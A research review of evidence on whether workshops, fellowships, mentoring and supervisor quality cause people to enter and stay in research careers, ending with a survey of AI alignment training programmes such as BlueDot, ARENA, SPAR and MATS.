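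Participants can also help one another without writing a paper together. A friend from the workshop might comment on a draft, suggest a journal or encourage someone to resubmit a rejected paper. Former participants told Blau and colleagues that many of them had stayed in touch and supported one another. The trial did not measure this kind of help.

The most likely explanation is that participants learned how to publish and build a career from senior people who knew their area and had read their work. Recorded lectures would probably not replace this, because the mentors responded to each woman's own paper. In *Biosciences Proposal Bootcamp*, trainees similarly received structured feedback on grant proposals from peers and faculty, and 96% of respondents said their proposal had improved at least moderately. An evaluator could test the explanation by randomly assigning some CeMENT applicants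 to the panels alone and others to both the panels and the feedback groups.

It is unclear how far the CeMENT result applies to beginners. The women in the early workshops had finished their doctorates about three years earlier on average, and most already had academic jobs. They could do research, and many may have mainly needed help publishing it. A physicist new to biology first needs to learn far more than two days of advice can teach.

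### Which outcomes short courses change

Short courses are most likely to work when they teach a specific skill that people can practise during the course. *The Otolaryngology boot camp*, a review of courses for ear, nose and throat surgeons, found benefits for knowledge, confidence and clinical performance over periods of less than six months, but the lasting effects were uncertain. Many Carpentries respondents began to automate tasks, which is weaker evidence that short courses also help with programming.

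Participants' confidence rises in nearly every survey, but it may also rise without a course. Feldon and colleagues asked students how confident they were in their ability to do ten research tasks, such as forming a hypothesis and analysing data. Students who had attended a boot camp were not significantly more confident after one or two years than those who hadn't. Researchers who surveyed only the boot camp students could have found that their confidence grew and attributed this to the boot camp.

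Growth in researchers' networks also needs to be checked against a control group. *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention* (2024) tested training meant to prepare early-career researchers to collaborate across disciplines. Participants' networks of collaborators grew, but the control group's grew by a similar amount. CeMENT shows that a short workshop can widen people's networks, so the effect probably depends on the details of the programme or the people it serves.

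Evidence that a short course can improve careers comes mainly from mentoring programmes. Besides CeMENT, the American Economic Association runs one for doctoral students and new graduates from underrepresented minorities. *The Long-Run Impacts of Mentoring Underrepresented Minority Groups in Economics* (Antman, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compared the programme's participants with similar people who earned doctorates in the same years. Participants were more likely to hold a tenured or tenure-track post, but did not differ on many other outcomes. The comparison was not randomised, so participants may already have been keener on an academic career when they joined.

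There is no good evidence that a few days of general training make someone better at designing studies or choosing research questions. Some people who run short courses have become more cautious about them. *An international consensus on effective, inclusive, and career-spanning short-format training* (Williams, Tractenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the conclusions of 30 specialists from ten countries, including four who had contributed to the Carpentries' reply. The group treats the study by Feldon and colleagues as the most extensive independent one so far, and accepts that short courses may be much less effective than commonly thought.

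Their 14 recommendations include training the instructors, testing what learners already know and sharing evaluation infrastructure. They also want courses to prepare people to keep learning on their own afterwards. These are specialists' views, not trial results, but they fit the evidence fairly well. Williams and colleagues consider short courses well suited to updating a skill or teaching one just before someone needs it. People retraining for a new discipline, as many newcomers to an interdisciplinary field are, may need much longer.

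## Do fellowships and long training programmes cause later research?

Unlike a two-week course, a fellowship gives someone time to learn a second discipline and finish a piece of research in it. It also costs far more, since the funder usually pays a salary for a year or longer. The evidence on fellowships is somewhat better than on short courses, because several large funders kept records of the applicants they rejected. Evaluators have used these records to compare fellows with rejected applicants, sometimes over several decades.

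The fellows did better on most measures. The fellowship may have kept them in the field or made them better researchers, which would benefit the field. It may also have helped them win money and jobs by giving them a well-known award to put on their CVs, which would mostly benefit the fellows themselves.

### Do former fellows stay in the field?

The US National Cancer Institute's Cancer Prevention Fellowship is probably the closest model for a young field. It takes people from biology, medicine, epidemiology and the behavioural sciences. In the 2014 survey that Faupel-Badger and colleagues analysed, former fellows were more than three times as likely as rejected finalists to work mainly on cancer prevention. The size of this difference was very uncertain, partly because only 13 of the rejected finalists worked mainly in the field.

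Part of the gap may come from where the fellows worked. The National Cancer Institute belongs to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which employed 39.5% of the fellows but only 10.6% of the finalists. The adjustment for employer put all government jobs in one category. Most fellows in government worked at the NIH, while most finalists in government worked at other agencies, where they may have had less chance to work on cancer prevention. Someone who stays on at the institute that trained them still adds to the field, but a programme can offer this route only if it has jobs to fill.

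The survey also asked people who had left cancer prevention why they left. Of the 38 finalists who had left, 22 said their interests had changed, compared with two of the 14 fellows. About a quarter of each group said no suitable job was available. The fellowship may have kept people interested, or the interviewers may have been good at spotting applicants whose interest would last.

The fellowship surveyed its alumni again in 2024, and the gap was much smaller. The table compares the results with those from 2014.

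| | Fellows, 2014 | Applicants, 2014 | Fellows, 2024 | Applicants, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People compared | 119 | 85 | 181 | 49 |
| Did some cancer prevention work | 88% | 55% | 88% | 59% |
| Spent most of their time on it | 52% | 15% | 49% | 31% |

The unadjusted odds ratio for spending most of one's time on cancer prevention fell from about 6.0 to 2.2 (95% confidence interval about 1.1 to 4.3). But the second comparison group is weak. *Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program* (Sherrer, Faupel-Badger and colleagues, 2026) reports replies from 189 of the 261 former fellows reached by email (72%), but from only 52 of 320 applicants (16%). Some of those applicants had turned down a place, a group the 2014 survey excluded. Sherrer and colleagues suspect that applicants with successful careers were more likely to reply. If applicants still in the field were also more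 likely to reply, the 31% figure for applicants is too high and the survey understates the fellows' advantage. The smaller gap is therefore not good evidence that the fellowship has become less effective.

The 2024 results also suggest that the fellowship may matter most for people from outside epidemiology, the study of how diseases spread through populations. Among respondents who did not work in epidemiology or public health, former fellows had about six times the odds of working mainly in cancer prevention (1.2 to 30), but fellows had no visible advantage among those who did. That would make sense, because laboratory biologists often need retraining to enter cancer prevention, while epidemiologists don't. But the comparison included only 37 applicants, and respondents gave their discipline at the time of the survey. Some fellows may have become epidemiologists because the programme paid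 for a master's degree in public health, and grouping respondents by discipline would then hide part of the programme's effect.

Stanford University's Biodesign Innovation Fellowship, which trains engineers, doctors and business people to invent medical technology, had a similar result. The fellowship lasts ten and a half months, and fellows work in teams of four. Each team spends a month observing clinical practice and typically lists more than 200 unmet needs. The team then chooses the most promising ones, designs possible solutions and plans how to bring them to market.

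*The Impact of Postgraduate Health Technology Innovation Training* (Wall, Hellman and colleagues, 2016) compared the careers of 93 former fellows and 120 rejected finalists from the same years, using mostly LinkedIn profiles. Of the fellows, 60% were working in health technology, compared with 35% of the finalists. The difference of 25 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 38, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

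The gap between fellows and finalists could still be due to selection. Medical doctors made up 38% of the fellows and 19% of the finalists, while people with PhDs made up 25% of the fellows and 47% of the finalists. The higher share of doctors is unlikely to explain the gap, because many doctors return to clinical practice, which Wall and colleagues counted separately from health technology. The lower share of PhDs might explain some of it, since people with PhDs often have other research jobs open to them. The way the data were collected may also have biased the comparison, because the staff who looked people up recognised some of the fellows' names and emailed fellows whose details they could not find.

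Wall and colleagues also found that, excluding clinicians, 72% of fellows were managers or above, compared with 48% of finalists. But they relied on job titles, so the head of a three-person company counted as an executive. Of the 56 former fellows at health technology companies, 25 worked for start-ups with fewer than ten employees. The fellowship may have encouraged people to start companies, which was one of its aims, but the figures do not show that it made them better leaders.

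### People who had not planned a research career

The applicants to both fellowships already wanted to work in the field. A programme may make more difference to people who are undecided, and the Vietnam War created an unusual chance to test this. The US government was drafting doctors, and those who joined the NIH's Associate Training Program could meet their military obligation by doing research. They usually spent two or three years working under NIH scientists in Bethesda, Maryland. The NIH also ran after-hours courses in basic science that, by some accounts, rivalled those of major universities.

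The draft made the programme attractive to doctors who had little interest in research. About 20% of eligible medical graduates applied in 1963, and near 80% did in 1971, according to anecdotal accounts. Anthony Fauci, who later directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, said he went to the NIH because he "didn't have any choice". He thought he would probably have practised medicine in New York without the programme.

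*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2020) follows all 3,075 male medical graduates who reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975, about 63% of whom took up a place. It compares those who attended with similar applicants who did not, using their complete career histories, including papers, patents, citations and NIH grants.

Those who attended were twice as likely to take a research-focused position after training and much less likely to switch to purely clinical work later. Over their careers, they also had more publications, citations and grants. They had more than 70% higher odds of joining the research elite, defined as people who had won a Nobel Prize, a place in one of two national academies, a Howard Hughes investigator post or a prestigious NIH grant. They also trained more successful researchers, as Azoulay and colleagues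 reported in an earlier version of the paper.

This is some of the best evidence that a long programme can turn people into researchers. It covers a large group over decades and does not depend on who answered a survey. The draft also reduced one kind of selection effect, because it gave many applicants a strong reason to apply that had nothing to do with research.

The NIH could still choose the most promising applicants, and it said it based its final choices on intellectual attainment and on interest and ability in research. Azoulay and colleagues could adjust only for what the surviving records contained, which excluded the transcripts and references that the selectors read. There is also no record of who received an offer, so the comparison group may include a few people who declined one.

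Many of the unsuccessful applicants would have spent those two years as military doctors. Others could join public health programmes such as the Indian Health Service. The study therefore compares research training with work that took people away from research at a formative stage. A fellowship today would probably make less difference if its rejected applicants could join another laboratory.

The programme seems to have relied heavily on the draft for recruits. It peaked at 229 trainees in 1973. The following year, with the draft effectively over, it could not fill its places, and by 1976 it had only 108 trainees. A new field that wants to recruit undecided people of similar ability has to offer them some other reason to join.

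Some programmes try to reach undergraduates. Woodcock, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Broadening participation*, followed students for 20 years to evaluate RISE and MARC, two NIH programmes that aimed to bring students from underrepresented minorities into biomedical research. Each campus designed its own version, but most offered research with a faculty mentor, help with applying to graduate school, conference travel and some money. MARC was more selective and took honours students.

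The researchers recruited participants in 2005 and matched them with students similar in 11 respects, including grades, subject, ethnicity and how strongly they intended to become research scientists. Two decades later, they used a national database of degrees to check who had earned a PhD. They could determine the highest degree for 96% of the students in the final comparison, a far higher share than in most alumni surveys.

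About 20% of the RISE students had completed a PhD, compared with 10% of their matched group. The figures for MARC were 34% and 15%. After further adjustment for grades and career intentions, participants in the two programmes combined had about twice the odds of earning a PhD. UCLA's summer programme in bioinformatics had a similar gap of 12 points, but this estimate was much less certain and measured entry to a PhD rather than completion.

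Two things suggest that the true effect of RISE and MARC is smaller than estimated. First, faculty choose participants partly for qualities that a survey does not record, such as persistence in the laboratory. Second, Woodcock and colleagues removed 131 comparison students who had funding from other sources. Those students were probably among the most likely to go on to a PhD, so removing them would have lowered the comparison group's completion rate. The study is best read as comparing a research programme with no funded programme.

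Even if the programme caused the full difference, each additional PhD would be fairly expensive. A typical RISE programme received about $600,000 a year and supported about 30 students, or $20,000 per student per year. If ten of every hundred participants earned a PhD because of the programme, each additional PhD would cost about $200,000 if participants stayed for one year and $400,000 if they stayed for two. The grants also paid for faculty research, and the other 90 students may have benefited in ways the study did not measure.

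### Do fellows publish more?

People can stay in research without becoming better at it. The best evidence that a fellowship raises output comes from *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011). The study used all applications for these grants from 1980 to 2000 and compared applicants whose reviewers' scores put them just inside or just outside the range for funding.

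Winning a fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, a 20% increase on the roughly five papers each applicant would otherwise have published. An ordinary regression gave much the same estimate as the near-miss comparison, which is reassuring because the two methods deal with selection in different ways. The gain is modest, and publication counts do not show whether the fellows' research was any better.

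Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, dispute the method. They interviewed NIH staff and found that the institutes considered more than scores when choosing which applications to fund. Programme officers read the full applications and argued for those that best fitted their institute's priorities, and the institute's director or a delegate made the final decision. Between 1996 and 2008, about one in eight applications got a decision that did not match its score, and the share ranged from 7% to 21% in individual funding rounds.

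A near-miss design can cope with some exceptions. If the score changes an applicant's chance of winning without settling it, the evaluator can scale up the result, much as Ginther and colleagues did for the CeMENT workshops:

effect of the award = jump in the average outcome at the cut-off ÷ jump in the share who won an award

If 85% of applicants just above the cut-off win a fellowship and 15% of those just below it do, the share rises by 70 percentage points at the cut-off. A rise of 0.7 papers at the same point would then mean that a fellowship leads to one extra paper (0.7 ÷ 0.7). The more serious problem is identifying the cut-off. The institutes made awards in several rounds a year, each with its own budget, but according to Heggeness and colleagues, Jacob and Lefgren grouped applications only by year and institute. An applicant who seems to have narrowly missed the year's cut-off may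 therefore have missed the real one by a wide margin, or may have cleared it.

Heggeness and colleagues preferred matching. They paired fellows with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds, in most versions from the same institute and funding round. Matching works only if the paired applicants do not differ in other ways that affect their careers. The economists argue that the institutes could not have seen any differences missing from the data either. That is hard to accept, because the programme officers had read each proposal and the reviewers' comments on it, and the data included neither. If the officers were good at picking future scientists from applicants with equal scores, matching would overstate the fellowship's effect.

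Evaluators of interdisciplinary programmes also need to know whether studying two subjects slows people down. *Productivity, impact, and collaboration differences between transdisciplinary and traditionally trained doctoral students* (Keck, Sloane and colleagues, 2017) compared 11 students on a programme about preventing childhood obesity with 25 conventional doctoral students from the same departments at the University of Illinois. The 11 had advisers from at least two disciplines and earned a master's degree in public health alongside the PhD. The master's took up much of their first two years.

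By the programme's fifth year, the 11 interdisciplinary students had published 56 papers (about 5.1 each) and the 25 conventional students had published 82 (about 3.3 each). The difference was not statistically significant, and it came from one interdisciplinary student who published 35 papers, while the other ten averaged about two each. About 55% of the interdisciplinary students had published a paper as first author, compared with 52% of the conventional students. The extra coursework did not obviously delay the interdisciplinary students, but the groups are too small to rule out a substantial delay.

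The interdisciplinary students' papers averaged 21.5 citations on Google Scholar, compared with 3.8 for the other students' papers. Keck and colleagues suggest that training in several disciplines led students to work on problems that more people cared about. But the calculation treats the 56 papers as independent, even though one student wrote or co-wrote most of them. If that student had joined a large, well-known research group, the group's reputation could account for much of the gap. The interdisciplinary students' papers also had authors from more departments, which is to be expected because each student had advisers in two.

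### Do fellowships attract later money?

Fellows also win more grants later. Heggeness and colleagues followed 14,276 people who applied for NIH postdoctoral fellowships between 1996 and 2008, leaving out those with poor scores. By 2015, a fellowship had raised the chance of winning an NIH research grant by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, depending on the matching method. For the R01, the grant that usually marks the start of an independent career in American biomedicine, the increase was 4.6 to 6.1 points.

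Much of this seems to have happened because fellows kept applying for grants. The fellowship reduced the share of people who never applied for NIH money again by about 10 percentage points. On average, fellows submitted about 0.7 more applications than similar people without a fellowship and won between 0.10 and 0.15 more grants. If between one in seven and one in five of the extra applications succeeded, they would account for the whole gain, even if the fellows' proposals were no better.

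Applying again is partly a measure of staying in research, so this result is still good news for a funder that wants to keep scientists. But people may also stay because an early award encouraged them, or leave because a rejection discouraged them. This is a serious possibility because, in the study of early-career grants by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt that Williams reported, Dutch researchers who narrowly missed a grant later applied less often and won half as much money as those who narrowly won one.

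The Dutch grants paid for research and included no training programme, so teaching cannot have caused the difference. A fellowship that taught people nothing might therefore still improve its fellows' funding records, especially with the funder that awarded it, whose reviewers would recognise its name on a CV. If the number of later grants is fixed, the winners' gains also come partly from grants that other applicants would have won.

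The NIH fellowships probably did more than this, since Jacob and Lefgren found that fellows also published more. Nobody knows how much of the later funding came from those publications, how much from persistence and how much from the award's prestige. A funder could test the role of prestige by asking reviewers to score former applicants' later proposals with names and earlier awards removed. If former fellows still scored higher than applicants who had narrowly missed a fellowship, prestige alone could not explain their later funding.

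### What would the fellows have done instead?

The measured effect of a fellowship depends on what rejected applicants do next. Most of those in the cancer and NIH studies had other ways to train. Faupel-Badger and colleagues included only finalists who had completed postdoctoral training elsewhere, and cancer prevention had many other programmes at the time. People who missed an NIH fellowship could work on a supervisor's research grant, take a place on a university's training grant, look for foundation funding or apply again.

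These studies therefore measure the advantage of one kind of postdoctoral training over another, rather than the effect of several years of research training compared with none. Heggeness and colleagues describe the NIH fellowship's main benefit as the freedom to develop one's own project under a mentor, which someone hired to work on a supervisor's grant may not have. An extra paper over five years may be a fair estimate of the benefit of that freedom.

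In a new field, people who don't get a fellowship may leave. When the Sloan and Swartz fellowships began, physicists had few other ways to earn a salary while learning neuroscience, so the fellowships may have had a larger effect than the NIH studies would suggest. That effect probably shrank as universities created other posts. The same programme can therefore be much more useful when a field has a dozen paid positions than when it has several hundred.

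A fellowship is also not always better than an ordinary research job. Heggeness and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Blume-Kohout, which found that American graduate students paid as research assistants were more likely to go into research-focused work than those on training grants or fellowships. The students were not randomly assigned, so the difference may reflect supervisors hiring the most promising students. But assistants also join a working project from the start, and may learn things there that fellows working more independently do not.

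Longer training also has drawbacks for trainees. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* cites evidence that people who took a postdoctoral post in biomedicine had lower lifetime earnings than those who skipped it. The post did help people get an academic research position, but their chances of getting one have fallen considerably over time. More research funding does not necessarily improve their prospects. According to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, when the US government increased the NIH's budget from the late 1990s, the output of biomedical postdoctoral researchers changed little, but they spent longer in temporary posts before finding permanent ones.

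## How much depends on supervisors and on the jobs that follow?

Fellows spend much of their time learning from one or two supervisors, and they need a job when the funding ends. Two fellowships with the same budget could therefore have quite different results if one has better supervisors or leads into a field with more jobs.

### Do good supervisors make good researchers?

Successful scientists tend to have had successful supervisors. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) studied this pattern in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, using the Academic Family Tree, an online database in which users record who trained whom. They looked at 18,856 life scientists, mostly neuroscientists, who had both a doctoral and a postdoctoral supervisor. They counted a scientist as staying in academic research if that person later trained at least one student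 or postdoctoral researcher. About 40% did.

The postdoctoral supervisor's record was the better predictor. For each additional person this supervisor trained per decade, the trainee's odds of staying were 8.9% higher. Five more people per decade would correspond to a rise in the chance of staying from 40% to about 50%. Part of this link may come from how people fill in the database. A laboratory whose members record everyone will seem to have trained more people, and its former members may record their own trainees just as carefully.

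Liénard and colleagues also compared the wording of people's abstracts and found that trainees were more likely to stay if their two supervisors worked on different subjects and if their own papers resembled the postdoctoral supervisor's. They think combining two kinds of expertise helps. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, found that this can also be risky. Among 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry, those whose supervisors had different expertise were more likely to train many students of their own, but also more likely to train none.

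Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, studied what students gain from an outstanding supervisor. They matched each scientist who later won a prize with scientists who had similar records up to the year of the prize, including citations, publications and number of students. Students could not have chosen a supervisor because of a prize not yet awarded, and both groups of students got their first jobs at similarly ranked universities. After adjustment for other differences, the future prizewinners' students had about twice the odds of winning a prize themselves (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 2.9).

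Ma and colleagues suggest these students learned skills that are hard to write down, such as how to choose a problem, frame a question or respond to reviewers. But they did not measure these skills, and a famous supervisor can also help by nominating former students for prizes. For about ten years after graduating, the future prizewinners' students had fewer citations than the others. They had more citations later, when some of their supervisors may already have been famous.

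The most successful students also worked on different topics from their supervisors and wrote a smaller share of their papers with them. Ma and colleagues conclude that students do best when they become intellectually independent. But anyone with a long career writes many papers after leaving their supervisor, so a small share of joint papers may be a result of success rather than a cause.

Good students also tend to choose good supervisors. Angrist and Diederichs (2025), in *Dissertation Paths*, studied about 8,000 people with doctorates in economics and related subjects from eight elite American universities. Students of prolific researchers published more, but there was much less evidence that a university's students published more overall when it employed more prolific supervisors. So prolific supervisors may mostly attract students who would have done well with someone else. Van Ours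 and Ridder, in *Fast Track or Failure*, reached the same conclusion about completion rates among economics students at three Dutch universities.

### What happened when professors suddenly left

One way to separate a professor's effect on students from the quality of the students they attract is to study professors who left for reasons unrelated to their students. In 1933, the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and "politically unreliable" professors from German universities. By the end of 1934, about 18% of the country's mathematics professors had lost their posts. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 and Berlin lost 5 of its 13, while many other departments lost none.

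Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used these dismissals to study 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics in Germany between 1923 and 1938. The basic comparison is between changes over time:

effect of the dismissals = change in outcomes at affected departments − change in outcomes at other departments

This comparison uses the change at Göttingen rather than the level, so it is not biased by Göttingen's long history of attracting unusually strong students. Events that affected the whole country, such as the Depression, should largely cancel out. The method assumes that the two groups of departments would have changed in the same way without the dismissals, and Waldinger reports that they had followed similar trends beforehand.

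Waldinger then related the students' outcomes to the change in each department's quality, measured by citations to its professors' earlier papers. The table shows the estimated effect of raising average faculty quality by one standard deviation.

| Outcome | Average for all 690 students | Effect of better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 points |
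| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These large effects seem to come from losing eminent professors. According to Times Higher Education, Waldinger ruled out the higher number of students per remaining professor as the explanation. Some departments lost professors with fewer citations than their colleagues, so the average quality of the faculty rose even as its size fell, which helped separate the effects of quality and size.

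This is stronger evidence of cause than the family trees, because the government dismissed people for their ancestry and politics, not for how well their students were doing. But besides teaching, the students lost people who could recommend them for jobs, and some had to find a new supervisor partway through a thesis. *Peer Effects in Science*, which uses the same dismissals, found that the quality of local colleagues did not affect how much established professors produced. Professors benefited from good co-authors elsewhere, but most students did not yet have contacts outside their own university.

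*Evaluating Professor Value-added* (Kikuchi and Nakajima, 2017) suggests that disruption is not the whole explanation. It examines a leading graduate physics programme in Japan where students whose professor retired, moved or died usually stayed and continued their projects under someone else. If some professors were much better supervisors than others, some students would gain from the change and others would lose, so progress would vary more among groups that had changed supervisor.

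Kikuchi and Nakajima estimate that having a supervisor one standard deviation better leads a student to publish about 0.64 more first-author papers in top journals during the doctorate. Changing supervisor had no significant effect on students on average, so disruption from the change is unlikely to explain the result.

These findings may be compatible with the weak effects in economics. The eight American universities all had many strong researchers, so even a student who missed the most prolific supervisor could probably find another good one. At Göttingen after 1933, the alternatives were much worse. A new field with only a few experienced researchers may be more like Göttingen in those years.

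However, it is hard to apply any of these results to a ten-week placement, such as a short alignment fellowship. Waldinger's students typically spent about three years on their theses, and ten weeks is only 6% of that. A supervisor could still make a large difference in ten weeks by suggesting a good problem or writing a reference, but a doctoral study cannot show how often this happens. Mentoring in general seems to have modest benefits. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence* cites an analysis of 166 studies, in which having a mentor had a correlation of 0.19 with academic success and −0.11 with dropping out. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one.)

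### Careers between disciplines

Even a well-supervised trainee can leave research if no employer wants someone who works between two subjects. Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024), in *Slow convergence*, examined 154,021 people who earned doctorates in biomedical fields between 1970 and 2013. They measured how interdisciplinary each paper was by the share of its references from outside its main discipline. They then used each person's papers from around the time of their dissertation to predict how long that person would keep publishing.

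Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% of researchers had stopped publishing within about eight years. Among moderately interdisciplinary researchers, it took more than 20 years for half to stop. The least interdisciplinary quarter also stopped sooner than those in the middle, so careers did not simply get shorter as researchers became more interdisciplinary. It may be best to draw on a second subject while remaining recognisable to employers in the first. That would fit Liénard and colleagues' finding that people with dissimilar supervisors were more likely to stay in research.

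Most people who stopped publishing did so early, as they looked for faculty jobs and approached decisions about tenure. Berkes and colleagues think university departments may be part of the cause, because they hire and promote people mainly within disciplines. The data cannot confirm this, since they do not record why people stopped or whether they wanted to. The publication records also came from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, so someone who moved into computer science and published only in that field could appear to have left research.

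The early exits do not seem to be due to unpopular work. Papers that cited other disciplines were less likely to fall in the bottom quarter for citations (11 or fewer). Berkes and colleagues also cite research that found that interdisciplinary researchers eventually won more grants and more money. This may be partly because people who had already given up research could not win grants.

Researchers who started out highly interdisciplinary became less so as their careers progressed, especially in the first few years after their doctorates. Those who started within one discipline gradually drew on others, and they accounted for the overall growth in interdisciplinary work. A new field may therefore be able to recruit established researchers from neighbouring disciplines as well as train beginners.

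### Does longer training produce better results?

If supervisors need time to have an effect, longer programmes should do more for each trainee. *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program Impact* (Vu, Arruda and colleagues, 2026) compared students' skills and results in two programmes at California State University, Long Beach. Both offered paid research with a faculty mentor, regular group sessions and help with applying to graduate school. One took 53 students for their last two years of university, and the other took 64 for their final year.

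| Outcome | Two-year programme | One-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| Published at least one paper | 26.1% (12 of 46) | 9.7% (6 of 62) |
| Entered a doctoral programme | 26.4% (14 of 53) | 35.9% (23 of 64) |
| Entered a master's programme | 34.0% (18 of 53) | 37.5% (24 of 64) |

The two-year students also rated their research skills more highly, but there was no significant difference in grades, awards or entry to graduate school. The study is too small to show that the programmes were equally good at getting people into doctorates. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 26-point advantage for the one-year programme to a 7-point advantage for the two-year one. Students were also not randomly assigned to the programmes. The one-year programme chose students partly for their earlier research experience, so many had more than a year's experience by the end.

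The publication gap is consistent with papers simply taking time. Two-year students published at a rate of 13% per year of training, compared with 9.7% for one-year students. A funder paying for 100 student-years could train 50 people for two years, of whom about 13 would publish, or 100 people for one year, of whom about 10 would. The shorter programme would send more people to graduate school in total, though some would probably have gone anyway.

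Short programmes can also look better than they are if evaluators survey participants too soon. Vu and colleagues cite a study of another two-year programme, in which students' ratings of their own data analysis skills peaked after the first summer, lost part of that gain by the end of the first year and rose again by the end of the second. The students had probably overestimated their skills at first.

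Among people with doctorates, Liénard and colleagues found no systematic link between the length of postdoctoral training and staying in academic research. Long postdoctoral periods are hard to interpret because some people are learning more while others cannot find a permanent job. The year someone entered the job market was a much better predictor. People who finished in later years were less likely to stay, which Liénard and colleagues attribute to a long-term decline in the number of independent posts open to them.

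### When supervisors or posts are scarce

A field gains a researcher when a capable beginner finds a supervisor and then a job. In the simplest case, the number it gains each year is limited by whichever of these is in shortest supply:

researchers gained = the smallest of (capable beginners, places with supervisors, posts)

Suppose a field has 200 capable beginners, 60 places with supervisors and 40 new posts each year. It gains 40 researchers a year because it has only 40 posts to fill. An open course that produces another 100 beginners wouldn't change that, nor would 20 more places with supervisors, but ten more posts would add ten researchers. More supervisors would help only if the field created more than 20 extra posts, because it would then have more posts than supervised places.

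Real fields are more flexible than this. Employers can choose better people when more apply, and some trained people create jobs by winning grants or founding organisations. Supervisors can also take on extra students. Ma and colleagues found that the more students a supervisor had, the less successful they were individually, but the total number who become researchers can still rise. If a supervisor goes from four students to six and each one's chance of becoming a researcher falls from 25% to 20%, the expected number of researchers rises from 1.0 to 1.2.

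The economics study suggests that supervisors are not always scarce. Angrist and Diederichs found that the research output of a university's graduates rose in proportion to their number, with no sign that larger classes did worse. They conclude that such a university can best increase its graduates' total output of good papers by training more students. But a minority of the faculty did most of the supervising, so many of their colleagues may have had room for more students. A field with a dozen experienced researchers may not have that spare capacity.

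Adding supervisors takes time because most are former trainees who stayed in the field. A researcher who leaves after eight years might have supervised students for another 20. Berkes and colleagues therefore argue for helping interdisciplinary researchers stay in research early in their careers, which would also leave more people to train the next generation. Recruiting established researchers from other fields could be quicker, though they would need to learn the new subject first. Waldinger's results suggest that the quality of supervisors matters as well as their number.

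People in service jobs, like some bioinformaticians, have little chance to supervise new researchers. A funder that wants the field to keep growing would therefore need to pay for posts where people can lead their own projects and supervise students.

A funder can get some idea of what a field lacks by looking at who cannot find a place and which jobs stay unfilled. Employers who cannot fill research posts, as in bioinformatics during the genome project, need more trained people. Strong applicants who cannot find a supervisor are a sign of too few supervisors, and trained people who leave because they cannot find work are a sign of too few jobs. If alignment is short of supervisors, another introductory course may mostly lengthen the queue for fellowships, and paying experienced researchers to spend more time supervising may do more good.

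## How does alignment recruit and train people, and whom does it lack?

Fellowships have become the usual way into alignment research. In late 2026, a newcomer can start with a free online course, learn technical skills at an in-person course, spend some months on a part-time supervised project, and then apply for a paid full-time fellowship, though few people take every step. Non-profits run most of these programmes, and AI companies have begun their own. Some researchers still enter the field with a PhD.

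The field they are trying to enter is small. BlueDot, the largest course provider, published an interview in October 2026 in which its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, said that two to three thousand people were working full-time on making AI go well. That figure probably includes people in policy and operations as well as researchers.

### The main programmes

BlueDot began in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge, England. More than 10,000 people have taken its courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, according to BlueDot's *About us*. Its course for people with a technical background has six units, according to BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety*. For each unit, participants read and write for two or three hours, then join about eight others and a facilitator for a two-hour video call. Neuromatch Academy used groups of a similar size to keep its online students attending. The course's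 thirty hours are enough for an overview of the field but not for learning to do research in it. BlueDot also uses the course to look for promising people, whom it introduces to employers and fellowship organisers.

ARENA and ML4Good teach practical skills in person. ML4Good runs nine-day camps for people who have taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course. ARENA's course in London is longer and more technical. It starts with an optional week on the basics. Participants then spend a week each on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) and tests of what models can do, and finish with a project. They program in pairs, and an algorithm uses their daily feedback to match them with people they work well with.

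ARENA's course is no longer for complete beginners. Of the 26 people who finished the May–June 2026 course, 12 held or were working towards a doctorate, and eight had come from alignment jobs or other fellowships. ARENA reports both 30 and 35 offers for that course, but 35 fits better because 27 people started and eight could not come.

In SPAR, beginners spend three months working part-time and remotely on a research project proposed by a mentor. SPAR had more than 130 projects in spring 2026, and applications have since risen from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Kairos, the non-profit that runs SPAR, says many of the extra applications are weak, but the number of strong ones has also grown. AI Safety Camp has run similar projects since 2018 on a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year.

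The full-time fellowships are more selective, and many admit fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS is the best known. At LASR Labs in London, teams of three or four people spend 13 weeks writing a paper with a supervisor. Pivotal had 15 places in 2024 and 38 in 2025. The five-month Astra Fellowship takes place at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, California. It pays fellows $8,400 a month and gives those in empirical research about $15,000 a month each for computing, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*.

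Some people do several fellowships. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* introduces Jazon Szabo, who has a PhD in alignment from King's College London and completed the LASR Labs and MATS fellowships before joining ERA's. He also leads discussion groups for BlueDot. People like Szabo may be using fellowships as a series of short research posts, perhaps because the field has few permanent ones. Each programme can also count Szabo among its alumni, much as Woods Hole and the Brandeis centre could both count Mark Goldman.

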